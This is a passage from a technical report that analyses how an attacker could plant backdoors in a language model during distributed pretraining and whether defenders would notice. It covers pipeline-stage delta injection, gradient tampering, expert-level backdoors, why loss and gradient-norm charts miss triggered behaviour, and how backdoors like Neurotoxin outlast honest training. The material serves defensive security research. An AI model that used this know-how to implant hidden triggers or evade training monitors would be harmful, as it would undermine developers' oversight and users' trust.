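Decoupled DiLoCo offers some indirect evidence that a short delay matters little. It lets a recovering site rejoin with weights up to 24 steps old, and its models still performed about as well as those trained without failures. But these old weights came from honest training, and a backdoor that depends on a few precisely adjusted neurons could be more sensitive to delay.

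No known published experiment has tested a backdoor prepared for one pretraining checkpoint by adding it to a later one. Jagielski and colleagues note that gradients do not transfer between separately trained neural networks, except in fine-tuning. The exception is probably because models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same arrangement of neurons. Two nearby checkpoints from one run also share most of their arrangement, so a slightly old delta is more likely to work than one made for an unrelated model. How quickly that likelihood falls as training continues is unknown.

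### Public and secret base models

The attack is easier when a developer continues training an openly released model. Attackers can download the architecture and starting weights, then prepare and test a backdoor in private before the run begins. They would still have to account for any training since the release, but unencrypted updates would help them track it. A backdoor study of pipeline-parallel training also assumes that the attacker knows the base model.

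When a company trains a secret model from random weights, outsiders have no known weights to start from. Experience with another model of the same design would help an attacker understand the message format, but not which neurons do what. Releasing the finished weights later doesn't expose the run that produced them, but it could expose the next run if the developer starts from those weights.

### Targeted changes and general damage

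What an attacker needs to know depends heavily on their goal. Damaging a model can take little knowledge. Zhu, Liu and Han tried to prevent leakage by adding random noise to gradients. The noise contained no information about the model's weights or data, yet an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.6% with noise of variance 0.0001, to 45.3% with variance 0.01, and to 1% or less with variance 0.1.

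To do general damage, an attacker would therefore need only a way to get altered numbers accepted and a rough idea of how large those numbers usually are. Changes that are too small do nothing, and clipping may limit very large ones. Knowing the optimizer and clipping rules would help the attacker predict the amount of damage, but some damage is possible without that knowledge.

To plant a backdoor in a language model, an attacker needs to know much more. The attacker has to know where each altered number will end up and how the optimizer will change it, and needs weights recent enough for the edit to work. Access to the training data helps but is not essential, since GPT-6 Astra needed only the weights and a description of the backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors by altering gradients without reading the weights, but only in models with one or two layers.

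## Is access to part of the parameters enough?

An attacker who can change only some of a model's parameters can still plant a backdoor, at least in a small language model during fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) did so with access to only four of the model's sixteen layers, without seeing the training text or the model's answers. Large training runs split the model across many machines and messages, so an attacker who compromises one device or intercepts one message may reach only a small part of it.

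### How training systems divide a model

| Method | What each piece contains | What passes between machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stages | Several consecutive layers | Activations and their gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, usually within one site |
| Sharded optimizer | A slice of the parameter list, with the optimizer's averages for it | Gradients and updated weights for that slice |
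| DiLoCo fragments | A group of layers or matrices | Pseudo-gradients or weights, one fragment at a time |

Developers often combine these methods. *SENTINEL* describes training with several data-parallel copies of each pipeline stage. A link between two copies of the second stage carries only that stage's gradients.

With a sharded optimizer, an attacker inside one machine's network card might see only that machine's slice, while someone who controls the whole long-distance link would see every slice.

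DiLoCo sends its fragments one at a time over the same link. In the layer-based version, a model with six layers and three fragments would send layers 1 and 4 together, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 6. Decoupled DiLoCo groups individual matrices instead, so one fragment can contain matrices from both early and late layers. Altering a single message affects only one fragment, but an attacker who stays on the link for 24 steps can alter them all.

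*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compared three ways of dividing a model with 2 billion parameters. All three averaged between 54.4 and 55.4 on text tasks. Developers could therefore choose a division for security reasons with little effect on these scores, but no one knows which division is safest.

### Adding a behavior by adding a vector

Ersoy and colleagues relied on task arithmetic, a technique that Ilharco and colleagues introduced for editing models. Subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of a copy fine-tuned for some task gives a task vector. Adding this vector to another copy of the model tends to make it better at the task, and subtracting the vector tends to make it worse at it.

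Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the pretrained model and 2.3 after fine-tuning on legal questions. The task vector's entry for that weight is 0.3. If the same weight is 1.9 in a chemistry model made from the same pretrained model, adding the vector gives 2.2, and adding half of it gives 2.05. In practice, the resulting model often handles both law and chemistry questions, though this isn't guaranteed.

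A backdoor can also be treated as a task. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtracted the parameters of a cleanly fine-tuned image classifier from those of a backdoored one trained for the same purpose. Adding more of the resulting vector to a clean model sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) and left accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Some entries in a backdoor vector matter more than others. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors and kept only the entries that had the same sign in all of them. This gave the strongest attack in seven of eight comparisons, beating versions that kept the same number of randomly chosen entries. An attacker limited to an arbitrary part of the model might therefore do worse than one who can choose the part.

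### A backdoor from one of four stages

Ersoy and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. They divided its layers into four equal pipeline stages and gave the attacker the second. The other participants wanted to fine-tune the model on conversations about finance.

Before the shared fine-tuning began, the attacker downloaded the same public model and trained a private copy, changing only the second stage. The private copy learned to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to respond safely otherwise. The attacker then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get a delta for that stage. During the shared fine-tuning, the attacker added this delta to its own stage in small portions.

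Another language model then judged whether the finished model's answers to harmful requests were safe. It rated 80% of them safe without the trigger and 6% with it, which is an ASR of 94%. A model fine-tuned without the attack also gave unsafe answers about 20% of the time, so fine-tuning on finance had probably itself weakened the safety training. The loss on held-out finance data was almost the same with and without the attack.

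The researchers also tried adding the whole delta at the start. This caused a huge spike in the validation loss that would be easy to notice, according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, the company where two of the researchers work.

The finished models then went through another round of safety training, which erased the backdoor added all at once. The backdoor added gradually still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. Adding it in smaller portions may have helped it last, but the gradual version was also finished later, so honest fine-tuning had less time to weaken it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

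The safety training was also fairly mild, with 500 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, so a stronger round might have removed more of the backdoor. Gensyn notes that developers may find this kind of backdoor hard to erase if they don't know the trigger.

Ersoy and colleagues say the attack does not depend on the subject or dataset the model is learning. The attacker prepared the delta without any finance data, which supports this claim, but the researchers tested only one model and one fine-tuning dataset. They also expect the attack to work during reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

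### How this differs from tampering in transit

The attacker in this experiment controlled the stage and could add the delta directly to its weights. An attacker on the link between two pipeline stages can't do that, because the weights aren't sent over it. The experiment is closer to tampering with a DiLoCo fragment, which carries weights or changes to them, though DiLoCo's outer optimizer could enlarge the delta.

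The attacker also knew the base model and exactly which layers were in its stage. Not knowing which layers would be a small obstacle, since Ersoy and colleagues point out that the attacker could prepare a delta for every possible stage. Lacking the base model would be a larger obstacle, and outsiders would not have it if a company were training a secret model.

The model also changed very little during the attack. Fine-tuning lasted 750 steps at one-sixtieth of the 0.0003 learning rate used in the earlier AdamW examples. Even if every step had pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would have moved only about as far as in 13 steps at the higher rate. The result shows that a prepared delta can survive some honest training, but gives little evidence about whether it would survive thousands of steps of pretraining.

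Finally, the backdoor only had to switch off refusals, which a model in the middle of pretraining has not yet learned.

### Planting a backdoor through gradients

Research on feature-partitioned learning, also called vertical federated learning, provides better evidence about what an attacker might do on a pipeline link. In this setting, several organizations hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank might know which customers repaid their loans, while a shopping site knows what they bought. The shopping site runs its data through its part of the model and sends the outputs to the bank. The bank uses them to make a prediction, compares it with the true answer, or label, and sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. As in pipeline parallelism, activations go one way and their gradients come back.

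Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, showed that an organization without labels could plant a backdoor. In a simple version of the system, the gradients reveal the labels. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three labels and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the negative number marks the correct label.

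A second method works without recovering the labels. The attacker finds one example it knows has the target label and records the gradient it receives for that example. It then trains its own part of the model with an amplified copy of that gradient whenever an example contains the trigger.

Liu, Yi and Chen tested this on handwritten digits, with each of two parties holding half of every image, and on photographs with text tags. For the photographs, the trigger was a tag that already appeared in 152 of 60,000 training examples, so the attacker did not have to add any. Most of those examples showed animals, and the backdoor made the model label them as buildings. The model learned both the backdoor and its ordinary task well.

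The absence of averaging also helped the attacker, because the altered gradients acted on its part of the model at full strength.

Later studies extended these attacks:

- *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) found that averaging gradients over a batch does not hide the labels, and used the recovered labels to plant a backdoor through encrypted messages.
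- *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) reports an ASR above 93% for an attacker without labels who poisoned 1% of the training examples.

In these attacks, the malicious party mostly corrupts its own part of the model. An attacker on the link between sites would have to corrupt an honest site's part by altering the gradients sent to it. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related attack in which a server sends back gradients that lead the client to train a backdoor into its own layers. False gradients can therefore plant a backdoor in another party's part of the model, although the server in this attack also controls half of the model and knows the correct labels.

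An attacker between two middle stages of a language model would find it much harder to infer the next word from the gradient, which has already passed back through many layers by that point. The attacker would also have to recognize the trigger from activations alone, and the trigger would have to appear in the training text often enough for the model to learn from it.

Some of the most successful attacks don't apply to training links. In feature-partitioned systems, each organization usually keeps its part of the model and runs it again for every prediction. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) exploited this with an attacker that behaves honestly throughout training and replaces its outputs only when the model is in use. They report that this attack was 2 to 50 times as successful as three earlier ones. A language model's developer normally runs the finished model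 on its own machines, so an attacker on the training link has no part in the predictions.

Liu, Yi and Chen found that giving the party with the labels an extra trainable layer stopped the backdoor on digits but not on photographs. Adding noise to the gradients weakened the backdoor but also reduced ordinary accuracy. Holding back the smallest gradient entries weakened the backdoor on photographs without reducing accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested this defense against backdoors in pipeline-parallel pretraining.

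### Which pieces matter most

A backdoor in a small image classifier can depend on a single layer. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained clean and backdoored versions of a five-layer network and swapped layers between them. The backdoor transferred when they moved one particular layer into the clean network, but not when they moved all the others without it. In larger image networks, the backdoor also depended on a small set of layers.

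Backdoors in language models seem to be more spread out. Gaperon is a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a short Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how this works in the version with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They saved the model's internal values on a prompt with the trigger, copied them piece by piece into a run where noise had replaced the trigger, and measured how much of the French came back.

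The model built up the trigger's signal gradually over about the first fifth of its layers. No attention head (a component that moves information between words) contributed more than about 3% of the effect. The middle layers mostly carried the signal forward, and one component of the last layer produced about 62% of the effect by turning the signal into French words.

An attacker doesn't seem to need the early or late layers, since Ersoy and colleagues' attacker held layers between 25% and 50% of the way through its model. In Gaperon, the layers in that region did little except pass the signal along. The models and backdoors differ, but the comparison suggests that an attacker isn't limited to the layers where ordinary training would put a backdoor.

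Access to part of the parameters may be enough because a backdoor can use abilities elsewhere in the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that responded most to the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. In Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two groups shared about three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. An attacker might therefore need to change only enough weights to connect the trigger to abilities the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

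Planting a backdoor probably depends less on the share of parameters within reach than on whether those weights can detect the trigger and influence the output. Direct edits to finished models have planted backdoors by changing less than 0.001% of the weights, so one of a hundred shards could contain more than enough. A pipeline stage made of whole layers can probably both detect the trigger and influence the output. A DiLoCo fragment made of scattered matrices, or an optimizer shard whose boundary cuts through a matrix, may be harder to use, but no known experiment has compared them.

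### Models made of experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many small subnetworks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token and weights their outputs. Training systems can place different experts on different machines, so a single machine may hold only a few.

In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by training two experts that the model rarely used for the chosen task. They tested three open models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, and report an attack success rate above 98% on most combinations of model and task. Removing the rarely used experts disabled the backdoor but substantially harmed the model's performance on other tasks.

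An altered expert affects only the tokens sent to it. If the router gives the expert 10% of the weight for a token, only a tenth of the change in its output reaches the rest of the model directly. Wang, Pang and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger that the router would send to the altered experts, which requires the whole model. They also trained the attention components, which every token uses, so their result does not show that altering two experts alone is enough.

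*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) restricts triggered inputs to a chosen group of experts while training the backdoor. An attacker who can alter only one expert's weights has no control over the router. The router also keeps changing during pretraining and could stop sending the trigger to that expert. No known experiment has tested an attacker who controls only one expert, without the router or the attention layers, in a model still being pretrained.

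## Would loss and gradient-norm monitoring show the tampering?

Loss and gradient-norm charts would probably show tampering that makes a model clearly worse on ordinary text, but they could easily miss a backdoor. Both charts summarize a whole batch, while a backdoor changes what the model does on a tiny fraction of its inputs. Some of the finer measurements that engineers have developed to find faulty chips would catch alterations that these charts miss. Checking whether each message arrived unaltered is more reliable than any of these measurements.

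### What an average loss can hide

Training loss is the average error on the text the model is currently learning from. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Held-out loss, or validation loss, is the same measure on text that the developer keeps out of training.

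If a trigger affects one validation token in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that token by 10 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, even though the model now gives the correct token about 1/22,000 of its former probability. If the trigger never appears in the validation text, the average may not change at all.

Training runs vary by far more than this even without tampering. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained small language models from several random starting points. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, repeated clean runs to measure how much they differed by chance.

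| Comparison | Difference in average loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Backdoor in the example | 0.00001 |
| Repeated clean runs, 135 million parameters, at the end | Up to 0.0005 |
| The same runs, at any single step | Up to 0.009 |
| Different starting points, 1.3 billion parameters, after 10,000 steps | About 0.001 |

These figures compare whole runs. Within a run, the training loss also varies from batch to batch because the text differs. As a rough estimate, if the losses on individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a batch of 4 million tokens has a standard deviation of 3/√4,000,000, or 0.0015 nats. That is 150 times the effect of the backdoor. The real variation is probably larger, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

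Held-out loss avoids this problem if the developer uses the same text each time. But the model keeps learning between measurements, and nobody knows exactly what the loss would have been without tampering. Even with a clean run for comparison, Ersoy and colleagues found almost no difference in held-out loss when they planted a backdoor through one pipeline stage.

More frequent triggers are easier to notice. If the trigger affected one token in a thousand, the same backdoor would raise the average loss by 0.01 nats, slightly more than the largest chance difference in the table. Developers could also record the loss on every validation token instead of only the average. A jump of 10 nats on a single token might then stand out, although training without tampering probably causes some large jumps too. The trigger would still have to appear in the validation text.

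### Which changes have to raise the loss

Adding a small delta δ to the weights changes the average loss by approximately:

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the average loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The first term is the effect of the slope, and the second is the effect of the curvature.

As an example, a model might have two parameters and a gradient of (0.02, 0). The loss curves sharply along the first parameter (second derivative 4) and hardly at all along the second (0.001). Raising the first parameter by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.02 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1², or 0.022. Raising the second by the same amount increases the loss by only 0.000005, so two deltas of equal length differ in their effect on the loss by a factor of 4,400.

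A delta therefore changes the loss noticeably if it goes far up the slope or far along a sharply curved direction, but may barely change it if it goes along flat directions. Untargeted tampering that damages the model on ordinary text raises the loss on similar held-out text, because the loss measures how well the model predicts that text. If the delta is random noise, the slope term averages out to zero and the curvature term grows with the square of the noise's size, so doubling the noise roughly quadruples the damage.

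Backdoors are different because g and H describe the average over all text. If p is the share of tokens that the trigger affects, the average loss is:

L = (1 − p) × L(ordinary) + p × L(triggered)

When p is one in a million, a very steep slope on triggered inputs adds almost nothing to the slope of the average loss. The formula for ΔL is accurate only for small deltas, but a large delta can also leave the average loss unchanged. The neuron in the earlier example outputs exactly 0 on ordinary inputs, so strengthening its connection to the wrong answer doesn't change the loss on those inputs.

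Experiments with hardware faults confirm that weights can change without much effect on the loss. Altenbernd and colleagues introduced errors into the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter model and compared each run with a clean one from the same starting point. The final weights differed from the clean run's no matter where they introduced the errors, but the held-out loss usually stayed close to the clean run's. Runs with a higher loss had relatively large weight changes, but so did some runs without a higher loss.

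In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) pretrained the same model on a healthy machine and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one. A loss chart can therefore miss changes to the weights, but because these hardware errors were accidental, the results don't show how often it would miss a working backdoor.

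### Gradient norms and update sizes

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and doesn't depend on the gradient's direction. If an honest gradient has a norm of 1, adding an error of 0.05 at right angles to it raises the norm to √(1² + 0.05²), or about 1.001. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the worst hardware error in any step was 5.1% of the gradient's norm, so even that error could have changed the norm by as little as about a tenth of a percent.

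Norm alarms are much better at catching huge errors than subtle ones. In most of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, the norm stayed around 2, but some errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a faulty machine that pushed the norm to about a million during one run but had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

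A gradient norm measured before sending misses later alterations, as EDiT's outlier test does, so the developer also needs the norm of the aggregate after it arrives and before clipping. Altenbernd and colleagues found that an infinite norm makes the clipping rule multiply every gradient by zero. A chart of clipped norms would then show an unusually low value for that step, even though the software had discarded the whole batch.

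A developer can also measure the updates themselves, after the optimizer has rescaled the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues calculated the typical update size in each group of parameters and tracked the largest of these values. It jumped immediately after a fault, while the loss rose gradually over the following steps. Their detector flags unusual jumps in this value and becomes more sensitive when the gradient norm also rises. When the detector raises an alarm, the software recomputes the step.

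Tests of the detector used models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and faults occurred about once every hundred steps. The faults raised the final held-out loss by 0.08 to 0.12 nats without the detector. With it, the loss was the same as in clean runs, and training took about 1% longer.

This is good evidence that monitoring updates can prevent general damage, but weak evidence about backdoors. Altenbernd and colleagues wanted to ignore errors that did not harm training, and they judged harm mainly by the loss, so a backdoor that left the ordinary loss unchanged would count as harmless.

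### Measurements inside the model

Xia and colleagues found that the size of a jump in the loss is a poor guide to how long the effects of an error last. They introduced errors into one worker's calculations while training two models of about 130 million parameters. Among errors in the forward pass, the part of a step that makes predictions, those in the queries and keys changed the final loss most. Attention uses queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens matter. These errors changed the loss only modestly when they occurred, while errors in several other components caused larger jumps that faded as training continued.

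Most of the other errors in the forward pass caused visible changes inside the model. Xia and colleagues measured how much each part of a layer changed the overall size of the signal passing through it. They compared each worker's measurements with the median of the other workers' at the same step, then with recent history. Query and key errors caused little visible change, so the researchers computed the queries and keys twice and compared short fingerprints of the results. The full set of protections, including a change to how the software scales gradients, increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

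Comparing workers is less useful against an attacker who alters the aggregate, because all workers then load the same altered weights and no unaltered worker is left to compare against. Comparing loss and gradient norms with their recent history might still help if the alteration changes them on ordinary text, but a neuron that activates only when the trigger appears would not change them.

### Agreement between copies of the model

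Poolside compares copies of the weights directly. Its larger Laguna model has 226 billion parameters and was pretrained on 6,144 GPUs. In large runs, Poolside periodically hashes the weights on different replicas to check that they are identical bit for bit. These checks found faulty machines and several software bugs, including one that stored some optimizer settings more precisely on one replica than on the others.

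As in the ring all-reduce example, such a check cannot detect an alteration that reaches every copy. Altenbernd and colleagues point out the same weakness for hardware faults, since aggregation can spread a corrupted gradient to every replica.

In DiLoCo, the sites' copies of the model are supposed to differ during local steps, so developers would have to compare the shared weights immediately after an outer update, when every site should have the same ones.

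### When a harmful update looks ordinary

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to the updates could do harm. Many early defenses had compared the sites' updates on the assumption that a harmful one had to differ greatly from the rest. The attacker in the paper controls either some of the workers or only their communication with the server, so the threat model includes tampering in transit. In the experiments, the attacker controlled up to 12 of 51 workers.

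Honest updates differ because each worker trains on different data. If the honest values for one parameter average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 0.8 looks normal. But if 12 of the 51 workers always send 0.8, they lower the average by about 0.05 per round. Over 100 rounds this adds up to 4.7 if nothing corrects it, while the honest workers' random variation partly cancels and typically adds up to about 0.25.

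Baruch and colleagues tested small networks for reading handwritten digits, with about 80,000 parameters, and for classifying photographs, with about a million. They compared plain averaging with Krum and two other defenses. Trimmed mean leaves out the values furthest from the median for each parameter, and Bulyan combines this with Krum. The results for a backdoor with a visual pattern as its trigger were:

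| Rule | Digits, ASR | Digits, ordinary accuracy | Photographs, ASR | Photographs, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | – | 96.1% | – | 59.6% |
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 96.0% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 95.3% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 51.9% |

Plain averaging did best here because it diluted the malicious updates with all the honest ones, while the defenses discarded many honest updates. But it was not safe in general, because in another test on digits, where the attacker made larger changes, the ASR under plain averaging rose to 100%, with ordinary accuracy at 95.6%.

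The same approach could also lower the model's overall accuracy. In a test on photographs, with about a fifth of the workers corrupted, accuracy fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect would notice losses this large on a chart. The backdoor changed accuracy on digits by at most one percentage point, which would be much harder to notice.

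### How defenses began to use history

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, explained why the earlier defenses failed. They proved that if a rule for combining updates ignores which worker sent which update in earlier rounds, attackers can cause an error that further training never removes, even on simple problems. Trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all ignore this history.

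Their remedy is worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients, like the one Adam keeps, instead of the latest gradient. With a decay rate of 0.9, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the honest values in the example from 0.2 to about 0.05. Attackers who keep sending 0.8 are then about four standard deviations from the honest average, so they stand out.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centered clipping, which limits how far each worker's message can be from the previous aggregate. They trained an image classifier with 25 workers, 5 of them malicious in most tests. Momentum generally improved every defense they tried. With centered clipping, accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack was very close to accuracy without attackers.

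Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, tested a related method on a language model. The server combines the workers' momentum and rescales the result to a fixed length, so the learning rate alone sets the step size. The model had only 0.4 million parameters and learned to predict characters in Shakespeare's text, with 3 malicious workers out of 20. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, the method reached a perplexity of 10.7 when combined with Krum, compared with 11.6 for ordinary momentum (lower is better).

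Neither reply shows that momentum stops backdoors. Bolatov and colleagues measured ordinary performance. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem, and their proof for centered clipping covers at most 10% malicious workers, so it doesn't apply when one of a handful of sites is compromised. The proof also assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout training. Attackers in federated learning studies have trained their updates to evade known detectors, so a defense that stops an older attack may not stop a new one.

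### What can a developer compare an aggregate with?

If an attacker alters the aggregate after the sites' updates are combined, there are no unaltered aggregates from the same round to compare it with, but a developer can compare it with those from earlier rounds. Centered clipping already uses the previous aggregate as a reference, and a developer could apply the same idea to each new aggregate to limit a sudden, large change.

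Data from past rounds is less helpful for detecting a small alteration repeated in every round. If the aggregate is always 0.05 too low, its running average is too low by the same amount. Worker momentum exposes a persistent attacker because the honest workers provide a separate reference, but there is no such reference here.

Recomputing the aggregate gives the developer an independent value to compare against. Ma and colleagues suggest a shadow replica, an extra set of machines that repeats a different worker's calculation at each step and compares the gradients. To detect tampering in transit, the developer would have to compare the recomputed gradient with the one the other sites received, because the sender's own copy would still be correct.

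Repeating every calculation takes a lot of compute. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, instead describes AEGIS, a two-stage system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University with a sensor and a verifier. If a system verifies only what its sensor flags, tampering that produces normal sensor readings goes unchecked.

Recomputing randomly chosen steps can catch tampering that loss and gradient-norm monitoring misses. If a developer recomputes 1% of steps, the chance of checking at least one altered step is 1% if the attacker altered one step, 63% if they altered 100 and 99.3% if they altered 500. This works well against repeated tampering with per-step gradients but poorly against a single altered pseudo-gradient.

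The recomputed result also has to be exactly reproducible, or the developer must allow for rounding differences that could hide a small alteration. Poolside had to switch some calculations to deterministic algorithms before its copies would match. Rerunning a long stretch of training and comparing only the final weights would not help either. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the weights drifted apart at similar rates on most faulty machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Once two runs differ slightly, ordinary training can widen the difference, so a developer should start each check from the same weights and compare one step at a time.

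### Checking the messages instead of the curves

A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that the sites communicated correctly. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) reports that training can stay stable even when the network loses some messages. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding errors in distributed training, detected 14 silent bugs in widely used training software, three of them previously unknown. Some made machines exchange data in the wrong order or skip an exchange.

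An attacker on the link changes a message after the sender has calculated it, so the developer can detect the change without repeating the calculation, either by authenticating messages or by comparing the sender's and receiver's hashes. Neither check requires deterministic training, an estimate of the normal loss, or knowledge of the trigger.

Ordinary error-checking codes are not enough to detect tampering, because an attacker who rewrites a message can also calculate a matching code. Ma and colleagues note that networks use parity checks or error-correcting codes, but these are meant for accidental errors, as are the fingerprints in *TrainSDC*. Protection against an attacker requires a secret key, as in message authentication, or a hash that the attacker cannot replace.

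These checks have to run between the training machines, not just between network devices. If another machine combines the updates, the developer also has to check the result, either by recomputing the aggregate from the authenticated messages or by using a test that takes less computation, such as the random-vector test in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. Re-adding archived updates takes far less computing power than repeating the training that produced them, so a developer could do this for every DiLoCo round.

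## Does an implant last through the rest of pretraining?

A backdoor planted midway through pretraining would probably weaken as honest training continued, but nobody has followed one long enough to know whether it would be gone by the end. The published experiments mostly cover tens or hundreds of federated rounds, or a few thousand pretraining steps. A large run can last more than a million steps, so a backdoor planted halfway through would have to survive about 500,000 more.

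### Why backdoors fade, and why they might not

Honest training gradually removes a backdoor because it keeps changing the weights the backdoor depends on, and training on clean data doesn't push them back. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with a simple case in which the attacker has changed one weight. An honest update might undo the change in any later round, so the chance that it survives keeps falling. If each round had a 6% chance of undoing it, the change would have about a 50% chance of surviving 11 rounds.

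AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data contains. This is called weight decay. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, calculate how much of an old update remains by multiplying together one factor for each later step:

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × (1 − γ₃λ) × …

Here γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay setting. If γ stays at 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, half of a delta remains after about 23,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Honest training rebuilds useful weights as they shrink, but not the backdoor.

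In the earlier example, the neuron's score of 3, multiplied by a connection of 4, added 12 to the total of a wrong answer that needed more than 5 to win. Weight decay would shrink both the score and the connection. After about 15,000 steps, each would be down to 64% of its original size, so their product would fall below 5 and the backdoor would stop working.

The argument that an implant lasts relies on the same neuron. Training on clean data corrects a backdoor only where the backdoor causes errors, and it causes none if the trigger never appears. The neuron outputs 0 on ordinary inputs, so its own weights get no gradient, and only weight decay and changes elsewhere in the network can affect it.

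Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw something similar in their word-prediction model, where backdoors triggered by common sentences tended to fade sooner than those triggered by unusual ones. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the model's weights, and participants updated only the embeddings of words in their own posts. In the image model, the ASR dropped after the attack and then rose again while only honest participants were training, so a low ASR soon after an attack doesn't prove that the backdoor has gone.

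An idle neuron is probably less protected from later training in a large language model than in the example. Most of these models use smoother activation functions, so an idle neuron usually gets a tiny gradient instead of none. Because Adam rescales updates, a tiny but consistent gradient can move a weight as far as a large one.

### Choosing weights that honest training leaves alone

Zhang and colleagues' attack, Neurotoxin, is designed to avoid the weights that honest participants change most. A small share of an honest update's entries usually accounts for most of its length. The attacker identifies these entries from the previous round's update, then trains the backdoor using only the other weights. In the simple case above, if the chance that a change is undone fell from 6% to 1% per round, the change would have even odds of lasting until about round 68 instead of round 11.

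"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves before its attack success rate (ASR) falls below 50%. The paper tests ten tasks, including predicting words in Reddit posts, judging the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, and classifying images. On Reddit, an ordinary backdoor's ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, the paper's method, the ASR stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

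On most of the tasks, Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as long. The advantage was largest for triggers that honest participants often used. The lifespan rose from 32 rounds to 122 with a single common word as the trigger, compared with a rise from 78 to 123 with a three-word trigger.

In all these experiments, the server clipped the norm of every update to the tightest limit that did not slow honest training, but this did not prevent durable backdoors. Adding a little random noise to the model helped more, cutting the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41 and that of the ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. The noise changes every weight, including those that honest updates rarely change.

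Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the backdoor's loss curved around the final weights. On an image task, the loss curved less for Neurotoxin's backdoor than for the ordinary one, so small later changes to the weights did less to disrupt Neurotoxin's backdoor.

These results apply only loosely to pretraining. The largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. The attacker took part in at least 40 rounds, so the experiments don't show how long the effect of a single altered message would last. The method also depends on honest participants' updates being concentrated in a few weights, and Adam's rescaling spreads updates more evenly across the weights, both in data-parallel training and in DiLoCo's local steps.

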